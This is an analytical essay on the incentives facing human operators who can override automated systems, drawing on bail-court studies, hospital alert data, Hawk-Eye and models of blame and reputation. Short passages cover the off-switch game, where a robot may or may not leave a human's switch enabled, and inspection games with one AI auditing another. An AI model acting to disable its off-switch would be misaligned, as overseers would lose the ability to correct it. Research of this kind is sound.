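# Game-theoretic incentives for human operators who can override automated systems

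## The override decision and what counts as using it too much or too little

Many automated systems act or recommend an action but let a person overrule them. A bail judge may release a defendant whom a computed risk score marks for detention, and a worker on an assembly line can stop it by pulling a cord. The person who can overrule the system is the *operator*, and an *override* is the operator's decision to replace or stop what the system would do. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. It applies to overrides because the operator usually acts for somebody else and has interests of their own, which may lead them to override too often, too rarely, or without examining the case.

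European law treats the power to override as a safeguard. The European Commission's July 2026 text of *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act requires that the people who oversee a high-risk AI system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely with a stop button or something similar. Whether they will find it worthwhile to use that power well depends on what they stand to gain and lose.

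The operator should act on behalf of a *principal*, such as an employer, an agency or the public. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail courts in a large mid-Atlantic city, where the automated system is a risk score with a recommendation attached, the operator is the judge, and the principal is the public. The law there sets out the public's goals, which are to release most defendants before trial while keeping down missed court dates and new arrests. Often an *auditor* also checks afterwards, at some cost, whether the operator did the job properly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives a hospital example in which an AI tool flags suspected bleeding on head scans, a radiologist reviews the flags and makes the diagnosis, and a senior radiologist later audits the decisions.

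Gaube and colleagues separate monitoring a system from intervening in it, and the operator's problem can be split the same way. The operator first decides whether to spend attention checking if the system is wrong, and then, given what they have seen, whether to override it. A radiologist can fail at either point. One may study every scan closely but still defer to the tool against their own judgement. Another would willingly overrule a bad flag but never opens the scan, so telling them to trust their own judgement won't help.

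### The principal's threshold

In a hypothetical process line, an automated controller makes a stream of decisions, and an operator can stop the line before any of them takes effect. A needless stop, when the controller was right, costs the principal 10 in lost output. A missed error costs 100 in spoiled product and repairs. For simplicity, stopping a wrong decision or allowing a right one costs nothing.

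Let *p* be the probability that the controller is wrong, given everything the operator has seen. An override then has an expected cost of 10 × (1 − *p*), because it is wasted whenever the controller was right. Accepting the controller's decision has an expected cost of 100 × *p*. The principal wants an override when

100 × *p* > 10 × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > 10 / (10 + 100) ≈ 9.1%.

This figure is the principal's *override threshold*, and it depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If both mistakes cost the same, the threshold is 50%, and if a missed error cost 1,000, it would drop to about 1%. At 9.1%, the principal wants the line stopped in many cases where the controller is probably right, because a stop costs much less than a missed error. In a similar model by Angelova and colleagues, each judge releases defendants up to a level of perceived risk that reflects how the judge weighs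 the harm of misconduct against the benefit of release.

Suppose the controller errs in 2% of its decisions. An operator who knows nothing else about a decision should let the line run, since 2% is well under 9.1%. The principal then loses an average of 2 per decision (2% of 100). If the operator stopped the line every time, the average loss would be 9.8.

A full check takes time and attention equivalent to a loss of 0.5 for the operator, and it always finds an error if there is one. The operator can then stop the line exactly when needed, which reduces the principal's expected loss from 2 to zero. Because this reduction is greater than 0.5, the operator should carry out the check. Over 1,000 decisions, effort valued at 500 prevents 20 errors that would have caused losses of 2,000. At these values, checking every decision remains worthwhile until the error rate drops below 0.5%.

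### Overuse and underuse

An operator *overuses* the override by using it when the principal, knowing what the operator knows, would not, and *underuses* it by not using it when the principal would. On the process line, the threshold for overriding is a 9.1% chance of error.

Much of the research on human reliance on AI instead judges reliance by whether the advice was correct, which the operator could not know when deciding. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, gives the common definitions: over-reliance is accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Suppose an odd vibration raises the operator's estimate of an error to 15%. The operator should stop the line, because stopping it has an expected cost of 8.5 and letting it run has an expected cost of 15. In 85 of 100 such cases the controller will turn out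 to have been right, so an outcome-based count will record 85 instances of under-reliance even though the operator did what the principal wanted every time. At an estimate of 5%, the operator should let the line run, and the same count will record over-reliance in one case out of twenty.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) show in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the outcome-based definitions can also contradict themselves. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests they should have followed the AI more. Yet when researchers break down the losses, most come from people accepting wrong advice, which the usual definition counts as following the AI too much. Guo and colleagues instead use a rational decision-maker with the same task and information as the benchmark. They compare how often a person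 sides with the AI when the two disagree with how often the rational decision-maker would, and measure the person's shortfall in payoffs. They divide this shortfall into *reliance loss*, from siding with the AI too often or too seldom, and *discrimination loss*, from siding with it in the wrong cases.

They define over-reliance by overall frequency, whereas overuse and underuse are judged here case by case. An operator who overrides the right number of times but in the wrong cases has no reliance loss in their scheme, yet by the definitions above has both overused and underused the override.

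Judging operators by what they knew can change the verdict on an override. In 1979, a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began losing coolant. Emergency cooling pumps started automatically, but the staff cut them back. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the staff did not know about the valve and could not tell whether water still covered the core. They could see that the emergency water threatened to fill the pressurizer, which they wanted to avoid, so they reduced the flow, and the core overheated. The override was disastrous, but much of the blame may lie with the gauges. Whether it was overuse depends on whether a principal with the same gauges and training would also have chosen to reduce the flow.

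Under these definitions, an operator on the process line who never checks also never underuses the override. The operator has only the 2% base rate to go on, and at 2% the principal would let the line run too. The failure is the decision not to check, which still reduces the principal's payoff by 2 per decision.

### Why the override rate settles little

The process line shows a problem with judging operators by their number of overrides, even though employers and regulators can usually count them.

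| What the operator does | Share of decisions overridden | Principal's average loss | Operator's effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never checks, never stops the line | 0% | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Never checks, stops the line at random 2% of the time | 2% | 2.16 | 0 | 2.16 |
| Checks everything, stops the line for errors | 2% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Never checks, always stops the line | 100% | 9.80 | 0 | 9.80 |

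The best operator in the table has the same override rate as one who stops the line at random. The random operator does slightly worse than one who never overrides, because 98% of the random stops are unnecessary and 98% of the errors still get through.

Angelova and colleagues examined 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. A judge might depart from the algorithm's recommendation because of a different threshold for acceptable risk or a different prediction about the particular defendant. To isolate the quality of the predictions, the study compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. A judge who differed from the algorithm only in how many people to release would perform as well as the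 algorithm on this test.

At their existing release rates, the judges raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. An estimated 69% did worse than releasing defendants at random would have done. How often a judge overrode the algorithm had no statistically significant relationship with the judge's performance, so a court administrator could not have identified the good judges from override rates alone.

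These figures are partly estimates, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The study estimated this using the near-random assignment of cases to judges, and the 69% figure has a standard error of 14 percentage points. The researchers still found that most judges did worse than the algorithm when they changed the method of extrapolation and the definition of misconduct.

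Operators in other settings can also fail to distinguish recommendations that need correcting from those that don't. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites an experiment by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations.

Very high override rates can be defensible. Hospital prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, interactions and doses, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found average override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%. The share of those overrides that expert reviewers judged appropriate ran from 29.4% all the way to 100%. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support*, only 28 of 382 sampled alerts, or 7.3%, were clinically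 relevant. (The researchers drew the sample from 20 drugs whose alerts doctors frequently dismissed, so the figure for all alerts is probably higher.)

Although only 7.3% of the sampled alerts were relevant, whether a doctor should dismiss them all also depends on how much worse it is to override a correct warning than to heed an irrelevant one. Suppose that ignoring a relevant alert causes a loss of 100 and heeding an irrelevant one causes a loss of 10. The doctor should then override an alert only if the chance that it is irrelevant exceeds 100/110, or 90.9%. For a doctor who could not tell the sampled alerts apart, that chance would be 92.7%, just high enough to justify overriding them all. If ignoring a relevant alert caused a loss of 200, the threshold would rise to 95.2%, and the same doctor should heed them all.

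Operators at the other extreme hardly ever intervene. In *The triumph of lean production*, a BBC News report, Schifferes (2007) found that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord that stops the line 2,000 times a week, while workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled theirs twice. Schifferes attributes the difference to generations of mistrust between Ford's workers and managers. That is plausible, since better parts could hardly explain a thousandfold gap. But the report doesn't count the faults that workers let pass, so we cannot tell how many of Toyota's stops were needless or how many more Ford's workers should have made.

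An override rate is more informative when compared with an independent measure of how often the system errs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on generative models that write and test software, recommends this comparison and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine known to make errors is not reviewing it. This holds for the process line over a long enough run. If the controller errs in 2% of decisions and a check always finds the error, an operator with no overrides in 1,000 decisions has almost certainly not been checking. But an override rate that matches the error rate does not show that the operator is checking, because an operator who overrides 2% of decisions at random would also match it.

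### Some terms from game theory

Real operators have private costs, including the effort of checking and the blame that may follow a mistake, and they respond to what the principal and the auditor do. The discussion so far has mostly left this out and treated the operator as a tool of the principal.

A *best response* is the choice that serves one party best, given what the others do. If operators personally lost 30 for every missed error, they would lose an average of 0.6 per decision by never checking. They would lose only 0.5 by checking, so their best response would be to check. If they lost only 20 for each missed error, their best response would be to skip the check.

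In an *equilibrium*, every party is playing a best response to the others, so nobody can gain by changing course alone. The outcome can still be bad. For example, an operator who rubber-stamps, accepting the system's output without checking it, and an employer who finds audits too expensive to run may be in equilibrium even while errors cost the employer 2 per decision.

Some games have no equilibrium in which each side does the same thing every time. Suppose the employer audits every decision. The operator checks everything, the audits find nothing, and the employer stops paying for them. The operator then stops checking, and audits become worthwhile again. A party that randomises among its options is playing a *mixed strategy*. In a *mixed-strategy equilibrium*, each side's odds leave the other indifferent between its options, so neither gains by changing. The employer, for example, might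 audit just often enough that the operator does equally well by checking or skipping. Economists call games of this type inspection games, and *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) adapts them to AI models, with one model auditing another's work.

*Moral hazard* is the problem that arises when a person's effort affects others who cannot observe it. On the process line, a diligent operator and a lazy one both let the line run in 98 decisions out of 100, so their records for those decisions look the same. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) likewise describes the capacity for oversight that Article 14 of the AI Act demands as "invisible in the output". Moral hazard is a central concern of principal-agent theory, which *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) describes as the economics of delegation when the two sides have unequal information and may have different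 interests.

*Commitment* is the ability to announce an audit policy in advance and keep to it even when auditing is no longer worthwhile. Suppose an employer promises to audit one decision in ten, and the operators all start checking. The employer could now save money by cancelling the audits, but an employer with commitment continues them. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (2026) shows that without commitment, a promise to inspect at random is believable only if the principal (here, the employer) is indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting.

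The best-known game about a switch concerns the machine's incentives. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a robot would let a human switch it off. They found that a robot that wants to give the human what they want, but is unsure what that is, never does worse by leaving the switch enabled if the human is rational. This assumes that the person holding the switch will use it well. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) extend the game to a human and a machine with different information in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. They point out that the game's main results also require that the two share a single payoff and that giving feedback doesn't reduce it. Neither condition holds on the process line, where each check lowers the operator's payoff by 0.5 and the loss of 100 from a missed error falls on someone else.

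## How blame and private costs shift the decision to override

The 9.1% threshold on the process line comes from the principal's losses of 10 for a needless stop and 100 for a missed error. Mistakes also have consequences for the operator. A supervisor may berate an operator who stops the line needlessly, and a manager may look for someone to blame after a spoiled batch. These consequences can change the decision to override even when the operator's information stays the same.

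Suppose the operator shares the principal's losses but also expects a private penalty of *a* for each needless stop and *b* for each missed error. The operator then stops the line when

(100 + *b*) × *p* > (10 + *a*) × (1 − *p*), which means *p* > (10 + *a*) / (110 + *a* + *b*).

| Penalty for a needless stop (*a*) | Penalty for a missed error (*b*) | Operator's threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
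| 0 | 0 | 10/110 = 9.1% | What the principal wants |
| 10 | 0 | 20/120 = 16.7% | Underuse |
| 0 | 100 | 10/210 = 4.8% | Overuse |
| 10 | 100 | 20/220 = 9.1% | What the principal wants |

With a threshold of 16.7%, the operator who heard an odd vibration and estimated a 15% chance of an error would let the line run, against the principal's wishes. An operator with a threshold of 4.8% would make the opposite mistake at an estimate of 5%, stopping the line at an expected cost of 9.5 instead of letting it run at an expected cost of 5. At an estimate of 1% or 40%, neither penalty changes the decision.

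In the last row, the penalties don't change the operator's decision because they have the same 1 to 10 ratio as the principal's costs. Even an operator who didn't care about the principal's losses would choose well if the private penalties were 10 and 100. So an employer doesn't have to shield operators from blame, as long as the blame for each mistake is proportional to the harm.

Blame for the two kinds of mistake is hard to balance when one is much easier to see than the other. For example, a crime by a released defendant is public, while a needless detention usually goes unnoticed. Blame for missed errors can also grow large enough to make an operator stop the line without any evidence. Once the penalty for a missed error passes 390, the probability of error at which the operator stops the line falls below the 2% base rate, so an operator who never checks will stop it every time.

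### Blame for going against a recommendation

Often the penalty depends on whether the operator followed the system. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) model this situation in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*. The principal first chooses the rule an algorithm uses to recommend a safe or a risky action. The operator sees the recommendation, adds private information about the case, and acts. For a bail judge, jailing the defendant is the safe action and releasing them is the risky one. The loss is *c*₁ if the operator takes the safe action when the risky one would have turned out well, and *c*₂ if the operator takes the risky action and it turns out badly.

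The principal and the operator agree on those two costs. But the operator suffers an extra loss for a mistake made against the recommendation: Δ₁ for playing safe against a risky recommendation, and Δ₂ for taking the risky action against a safe one. The operator plays safe when the probability of a bad outcome exceeds

- *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂) with no recommendation,
- (*c*₁ + Δ₁) / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ₁) when the algorithm recommends the risky action,
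- *c*₁ / (*c*₁ + *c*₂ + Δ₂) when the algorithm recommends the safe action.

A recommendation therefore improves the decision by giving the operator information that changes their estimate of the probability. But it also moves the threshold that the estimate has to pass, which makes the decision worse from the principal's point of view.

On the process line, stopping is the safe action and the controller's decision to carry on is a risky recommendation. An extra loss of 10 for a needless stop gives the 16.7% in the table. McLaughlin and Spiess's model does not cover the table's 4.8%, which applies when the operator is blamed for an error after following the controller, because they penalise only mistakes made against the recommendation.

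The same figure appears in their model if an alarm recommends stopping and the operator can override it by letting the line run. With an extra loss of 100 for an error let through against the alarm, the operator overrides only when the chance of an error is 4.8% or less. The principal wants the operator to override whenever that chance is 9.1% or less, so the operator overrides too rarely. Extra blame for missed errors can thus produce too many overrides or too few, depending on what happens if the operator does nothing.

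McLaughlin and Spiess give two sources for the extra loss. The first is institutional. A bad outcome may bring an audit, a lawsuit or a backlash, and a decision that went against the recommendation is harder to defend. A manager who hires someone the screening software advised against will find the choice harder to justify if the new employee performs badly. The second source is psychological. In prospect theory, a leading account of how people choose under risk, people compare outcomes with a reference point and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If following the recommendation is the reference point and losses weigh λ times as much as gains, then Δ₁ = (λ − 1)*c*₁ and Δ₂ = (λ − 1)*c*₂. For an operator who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, the extra losses on the process line are exactly 10 and 100. The thresholds would then move to 16.7% and 4.8% even if the operator faced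 no institutional consequences.

The operator may also incur a flat cost for any deviation, right or wrong, such as having to fill in a form after each stop. If the form costs the operator 10, the threshold for stopping the line rises to 20/110, or 18.2%. If it costs 100, the operator gains nothing by stopping, even when certain of an error. A penalty of 100 for needless stops alone would raise the threshold to 52.4%, but an operator who was certain of an error would still stop. An employer who wants to discourage needless overrides therefore does less damage by penalising only those than by making every override burdensome.

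Stronger blame for deviating makes operators follow recommendations more often, and in this model it never lowers the principal's losses. McLaughlin and Spiess also prove that giving a recommendation can be worse than giving none. To see how, suppose the system's planned action is equally likely to be right or wrong, the operator loses 10 by either following a wrong action or overriding a right one, and the operator's own judgement is correct 90% of the time. Working alone, the operator loses 1 per decision on average.

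Suppose the operator now also sees a recommendation that is independently correct 55% of the time, and any mistake made against it carries an extra penalty of 70. When the operator disagrees with the recommendation, the operator is still about 88% likely to be right. But overriding it has an expected loss of 9.6 (a 12% chance of losing 80), while following it has an expected loss of 8.8. The operator therefore always follows the recommendation, and the principal's average loss rises from 1 to 4.5.

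The analysis so far assumes that the operator and the principal agree on the basic costs of the two mistakes. McLaughlin and Spiess note that if the two sides already disagree about these costs, pressure to follow the recommendation may improve decisions. In the last row of the first table, for example, an operator who dreads missed errors stops the line too readily, and a penalty for needless stops restores the right threshold.

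### Recommending less often, or not at all

One remedy is to change the algorithm's recommendations while leaving the blame in place. If operators are too afraid to override a recommendation to play safe, the algorithm can give that recommendation less often, so that fear distorts fewer decisions. Another remedy is for the algorithm to make no recommendation when it is unsure, so that operators have nothing to override and decide the case on its merits.

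McLaughlin and Spiess illustrate both with a simple example. The operator and the system each see a separate number, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the risky action turns out badly when the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The table shows the principal's average loss when either mistake causes a loss of 10. In the right-hand column, blame is so heavy that the operator overrides a recommendation to play safe only when certain the risky action will turn out well.

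| Advice to the operator | Loss without blame | Loss with heavy blame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Recommends safe when the system's number is above 1/2 | 1.25 | 1.88 |
| Recommends safe or risky, with the best cut-off | 1.25 | 1.67 |
| Recommends safe, risky or nothing, with the best cut-offs | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Without blame, the best cut-off is 1/2. With heavy blame it rises to 2/3, so the system recommends the safe action in a third of cases instead of half. The higher cut-off recovers only a third of the loss that blame causes, because recommendations to take the risky action then cover two-thirds of all cases, including some that look fairly dangerous, and the operator learns less from them.

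Letting the system stay silent in some cases works better. With heavy blame, the best system recommends the risky action for the lowest 40% of its numbers, stays silent for the next 40%, and recommends the safe action only for the top 20%. Adding silence as a third message reduces the loss by 0.67 with heavy blame. It reduces the loss by 0.42 even without blame, because three possible messages carry more information than two. The other 0.25 comes from leaving the operator free to choose in the uncertain cases.

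Withholding a risk score that the operator would otherwise see in full destroys information. Suppose a doctor treats any score above 50% as a recommendation to order a test. A score of 52% hardly favours testing, yet a doctor who ignores it and misses a disease may get the full blame for overriding the system. Hiding scores close to 50% removes that pressure in the cases where the score is least informative. The doctor can no longer tell a 48% from a 52%, which matters little, but hiding a wider range of scores loses more information.

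Operators need to understand a lot for these remedies to work. The model assumes that they know the recommendation rule and interpret it correctly, including that a recommendation no longer matches what the system would do if it were in charge. It also assumes that withholding a recommendation doesn't itself expose operators to blame. A hospital would undo the benefit if it later asked why a doctor had ignored a hidden score of 52%.

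### Kentucky's bail recommendations

The model is hard to test on real operators because a new algorithm usually introduces predictions and recommendations together. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found a case in which the predictions came first. From March 2011, Kentucky scored defendants from 0 to 24 using a fixed checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions, mostly about their criminal history. A court officer telephoned the judge and could report whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 and above), but not the score itself.

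On June 8, 2011, a new state law began recommending that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. High-risk cases got no recommendation, and the risk scoring stayed the same. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk."

Judges already had access to the risk levels, so the law should have changed little if recommendations only convey predictions. If recommendations make some mistakes less harmful to the judge, lenient decisions should have become more common in low- and moderate-risk cases and stayed about the same in high-risk ones. Albright tested these two possibilities on more than 130,000 cases. Before the law, judges set no money bail for 31% of low- and moderate-risk defendants. The law raised that share by about 15 percentage points, or roughly half, relative to high-risk cases.

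A narrower comparison is between defendants with nearly the same score on either side of the cut-off at 14. Before the law, those just below it already received lenient bail 6.5 percentage points more often, partly because the judge heard "moderate" instead of "high". After the law, the gap was 12.7 percentage points. The 6.2-point increase is the estimated effect of the recommendation on marginal cases, which is large compared with the 16% of defendants with a score of 14 who received lenient bail.

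The law also made it compulsory for judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, so some of the increase might come from judges hearing the prediction for the first time. To find out how much, Albright used the boundary between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation doesn't. The gap in lenient bail there was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 after it, which implies that judges had already been using the labels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the other 20% leaves an effect of 4.6 to 6.2 points, a rise of 30 to 40% in lenient decisions. (Albright's March 2024 draft put the rise at 50%.)

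The 30 to 40% range covers only the uncertainty about the labels. It leaves out sampling error, which is considerable because there were less than three months of cases before the law. It also relies on judges having used the labels equally often at both boundaries. I trust the direction of the effect more than its exact size.

Another test almost entirely avoids the problem of the labels. It looks at defendants who faced only misdemeanour charges and had a score of zero, with no convictions, pending cases or missed court dates. Judges hardly need an algorithm to see that these defendants are low-risk, yet the share given lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

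Albright's explanation is that the recommendation reduces the judge's share of the blame. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended release. Similarly, a process-line operator who expects extra blame of 100 for missed errors stops the line at 4.8%. If a recommendation to keep running removed half of that blame, the threshold would rise to 10/160, or 6.3%, which is closer to the principal's preferred threshold.

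It is unclear whether Kentucky's judges also moved closer to what the public wanted, because the study measured bail decisions and not the crimes or missed court dates that followed. Even with cover from blame, judges still required money bail in roughly half of the cases where the law recommended against it.

### Is it really blame?

Anchoring could produce the same pattern, because people who see a suggested answer tend to stay close to it even when nobody will hold them responsible. McLaughlin and Spiess cite experiments by Green and Chen and by Fogliato and colleagues in which people followed an algorithm more closely if they saw its recommendation before forming a provisional judgement. Blame for defying the recommendation should be the same in either order, so anchoring seems to have influenced people in at least those experiments. The Kentucky judges heard the recommendation before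 they decided, and anchoring would also have made them more lenient.

One way to separate blame from anchoring is to look for a time when blame changes but the recommendation stays the same, such as an election. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges facing competitive partisan elections. Just before an election, judges seeking another term became much more likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation to detain high-risk defendants. Shortly afterwards, their decisions returned to normal. Anchoring should be equally strong before and after an election, so this pattern favours blame as the explanation.

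But judges who fear the voters have reason to detain dangerous-looking defendants whatever the algorithm recommends, so the cause may not be blame for defying the algorithm in particular. Albright notes a similar pattern in the earlier bail study by Angelova and colleagues, where judges became harsher after police arrested an unrelated local defendant for a violent crime. Both findings fit a general penalty for missed errors, like the one that produced overuse in the first table. The extra caution before elections did little for the public, as rates of pretrial misconduct barely changed.

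In professional tennis, umpires cannot anchor on a recommendation from Hawk-Eye review, because the ball-tracking system can overturn a call only after the umpire has made it. *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) compares calls before and after tournaments introduced the review. The share of balls near the line that umpires called in rose from 42.8% to 49.0%. Umpires made fewer mistakes on balls that had landed in and more on balls that had landed out. For balls that landed just outside the line, the error rate rose by 8.5 percentage points from about 25%.

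One kind of error fell while the other rose, as would happen if umpires had shifted their threshold for stopping a rally. If they had simply learned from the corrections, both kinds should have fallen. The threshold may have shifted because wrongly stopping a rally is more embarrassing than wrongly letting it continue. The result shows that the prospect of public correction changes which mistakes people make. But these umpires were the ones being overruled, so we can only infer that operators with the power to override would react similarly.

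Kentucky's labels ranked defendants by risk without giving the actual chance of misconduct. A judge could therefore have taken the new law as information that "moderate" defendants were safer than the word suggested. The result for misdemeanour defendants with a score of zero makes this unlikely to be the full explanation. Judges may also have felt that they ought to do what the legislature asked, whether or not anyone would blame them.

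In the abstract on the Minneapolis Fed's website, Albright attributes the effect more broadly to a change in "the cost of certain decisions" and doesn't mention liability. I think this wording fits the evidence better. The study is good evidence that recommendations change decisions without improving predictions, but it can't distinguish fear of blame from deference to the law.

Blame for deviating also doesn't explain much of the evidence on overrides. Such blame should make operators defer too much, yet the mid-Atlantic judges often overrode the algorithm, and most predicted misconduct less well than it did. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that operators use their private information correctly. Many of those judges apparently didn't, and changing the penalties wouldn't by itself correct a bad prediction.

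### Taking over when interests agree

An operator may also hesitate to override for reasons that the principal shares. *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) studies a person and an autonomous machine that take turns controlling a system, such as a car keeping to its lane. Both minimise the same total cost, so there is no conflict of interest. Each attempt to override costs the person *h* in attention and effort and succeeds with probability *q*. The person should leave the machine in charge unless the expected saving from human control is at least *h*/*q*.

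Suppose reaching for the stop button on the process line costs 2 and stops the line in time on only half of the attempts. An attempt is then worthwhile only if a successful stop saves at least 4 on average. Since a successful stop saves 100 × *p* − 10 × (1 − *p*) on average, the threshold for *p* rises from 9.1% to 12.7%. An observer who knew only the costs of the two mistakes would conclude that the operator uses the button too little. But if the effort of reaching for the button counts as a cost to the principal too, 12.7% is the right threshold, and penalising the operator for waiting would make matters worse, while a faster and more reliable button would help.

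When the saving is large enough, the best plan in the model is for the person to override and the machine to request a handover as well, which makes the transfer certain but adds a further cost of *a*. Overriding alone is best only if the saving lies between *h*/*q* and *a*/(1 − *q*). That range exists only when *q* is at least *h*/(*h* + *a*).

In a companion paper, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), Banik and Hovakimyan simulate a drone descending to a target height. They set *h* = 0.3 and *a* = 0.2, so *q* must be at least 0.6. The best switching plan had an average total cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 for constant human control and 45.6 for constant machine control. A simple rule that handed control to the human whenever the drone was too far off target had the highest cost, 55.3, because it did not account for the cost of switching or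 the chance that the human would not step in.

The human in this test was also simulated, and the researchers set *q* in advance for each stage of the descent. The companion paper treats *q* as the person's inclination to intervene and suggests estimating it from past behaviour. That inclination may depend on the penalties the person faces, so an estimate made under one set of penalties could be badly wrong under another.

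## What an override tells others about the operator

An operator's manager rarely knows how able the operator is and has to judge from what the operator does. Operators know this, so they choose partly based on how the choice will make them look. Economists call this motive *career concerns*. Unlike a penalty for mistakes, it exists without anyone having to set it. Observers judge an override by what they expect able and less able operators to do, so career concerns can push operators towards the system's recommendation or away from it.

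### Siding with the system

If a manager on the process line rates operators by how often they are right, an operator gets the best rating by stopping the line only when an error is more likely than not. Such a rating treats all mistakes as equally serious, so it raises the override threshold from 9.1% to 50%.

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) uses career concerns to explain why managers copy each other's investments. Two managers decide in turn whether to invest. Smart managers have useful private information and dumb ones have noise, but neither knows which kind they are. The second manager may ignore their own information and copy the first, even when this is bad for the investors.

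Scharfstein and Stein believed that copying required smart managers to make the same mistakes, so that disagreement would be a sign of being dumb. In a comment on their paper, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed that managers also copy when smart managers' mistakes are independent. In the simplest symmetric case, managers use their own information only if it is more reliable than what everybody already believes. If a controller that is right 98% of the time replaces the first manager, an operator whose own judgement is right 90% of the time will never stop the line.

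The effect would be stronger if skilled operators and the system tended to make the same mistakes. Developers often train algorithms on experts' assessments, so a skilled radiologist may tend to agree with an AI tool even when both are wrong. Agreeing with the tool would then be a sign of skill whether or not the tool is right.

Operators can also have a reason to conform when nobody finds out who was right. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, studied firms that rely on a supervisor's subjective evaluation. In the model, as Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains it, a boss wants an employee to work hard at estimating some number, but can check the answer only against their own rough estimate. The boss therefore rewards answers close to that estimate, and the employee shifts the answer towards what the boss probably thinks. A manager who rates operators by how often they agree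 with the system creates a stronger version of this incentive, because operators can see the expected answer on the screen. Prendergast found that firms may do better to drop incentive pay altogether to keep workers honest, though workers then have less reason to make an effort.

### Overriding to look skilled

Levy (2004) reached the opposite result in *Anti-herding and strategic consultation*. Decision-makers who care about their reputation contradict public information and other people's recommendations too often, and some avoid consulting advisers even when advice is free. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (2024) considers a similar temptation for experts who can invest in an algorithm. If customers see not investing as a sign of high ability, less able experts may also choose not to invest.

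*Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (Weitzner 2024) models overrides as signals of a worker's skill. Workers know their own skill, and the algorithm is more accurate than low-skill workers but less accurate than high-skill ones. Ideally, only high-skill workers would override it. But this cannot be an equilibrium, because any override would then prove that a worker was highly skilled, and every worker would want to override.

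An example shows how much depends on whether operators know their own skill. Suppose a system is right 80% of the time. Half of the operators are skilled and would be right 90% of the time on their own, while the other half would be right 60% of the time. Operators' mistakes are independent of the system's, and the manager sees every override and later learns who was right.

If operators don't know their own skill, each expects to be right 75% of the time. When they disagree with the system, it still has a 57% chance of being right, so they follow it. This is also best for the principal if the two kinds of mistake are equally costly. But with the process line's costs of 10 and 100, a 43% chance that the system is wrong is easily enough to justify stopping. Always following the system then costs the principal an average of 20 per decision, compared with 7 if operators overrode it whenever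 they disagreed.

Now suppose that operators do know their own skill, and that both mistakes are equally bad. In equilibrium, skilled operators always follow their own judgement, and unskilled ones override the system in about 55% of cases where they disagree with it. The table shows the manager's resulting estimate of the chance that an operator is skilled.

| What the operator did | Operator proved right | Operator proved wrong |
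|---|---|---|
| Overrode the system | 73% | 31% |
| Followed the system | 54% | 13% |

An override improves the operator's reputation by 18 or 19 points whatever the result. An unskilled operator who disagrees with the system has only a 27% chance of being right, but the reputation gain means that overriding leaves them no better or worse off on average. Final decisions are right 79.5% of the time, compared with 85% under the ideal arrangement and 80% if the system ran without operators.

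Weitzner shows that operators make more of these overrides when the system is less accurate. Overriding a less accurate system is less likely to be a mistake, and skilled operators do it more often, so an override is a better sign of skill. In the example, unskilled operators override the system in 55% of disagreements when it is 80% accurate and in 41% when it is 88% accurate. The argument depends on at least some operators being able to outperform the system, so it should be weaker for jobs where nobody can.

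Career stage matters too. Prendergast and Stole's *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996) studies managers who adjust an investment over time and want to look like fast learners. At first these managers exaggerate their own information, but later they become too reluctant to change course. Similarly, a new operator might override too readily, while a veteran who has let the same kind of decision run for years might be slow to start overriding it.

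Lukyanov (2025), in *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice*, gives another reason why established experts are cautious. Their risky advice is more likely to be followed, which makes their failures more visible, so they need stronger evidence before they recommend a risk. A bonus for successful risks can offset this caution.

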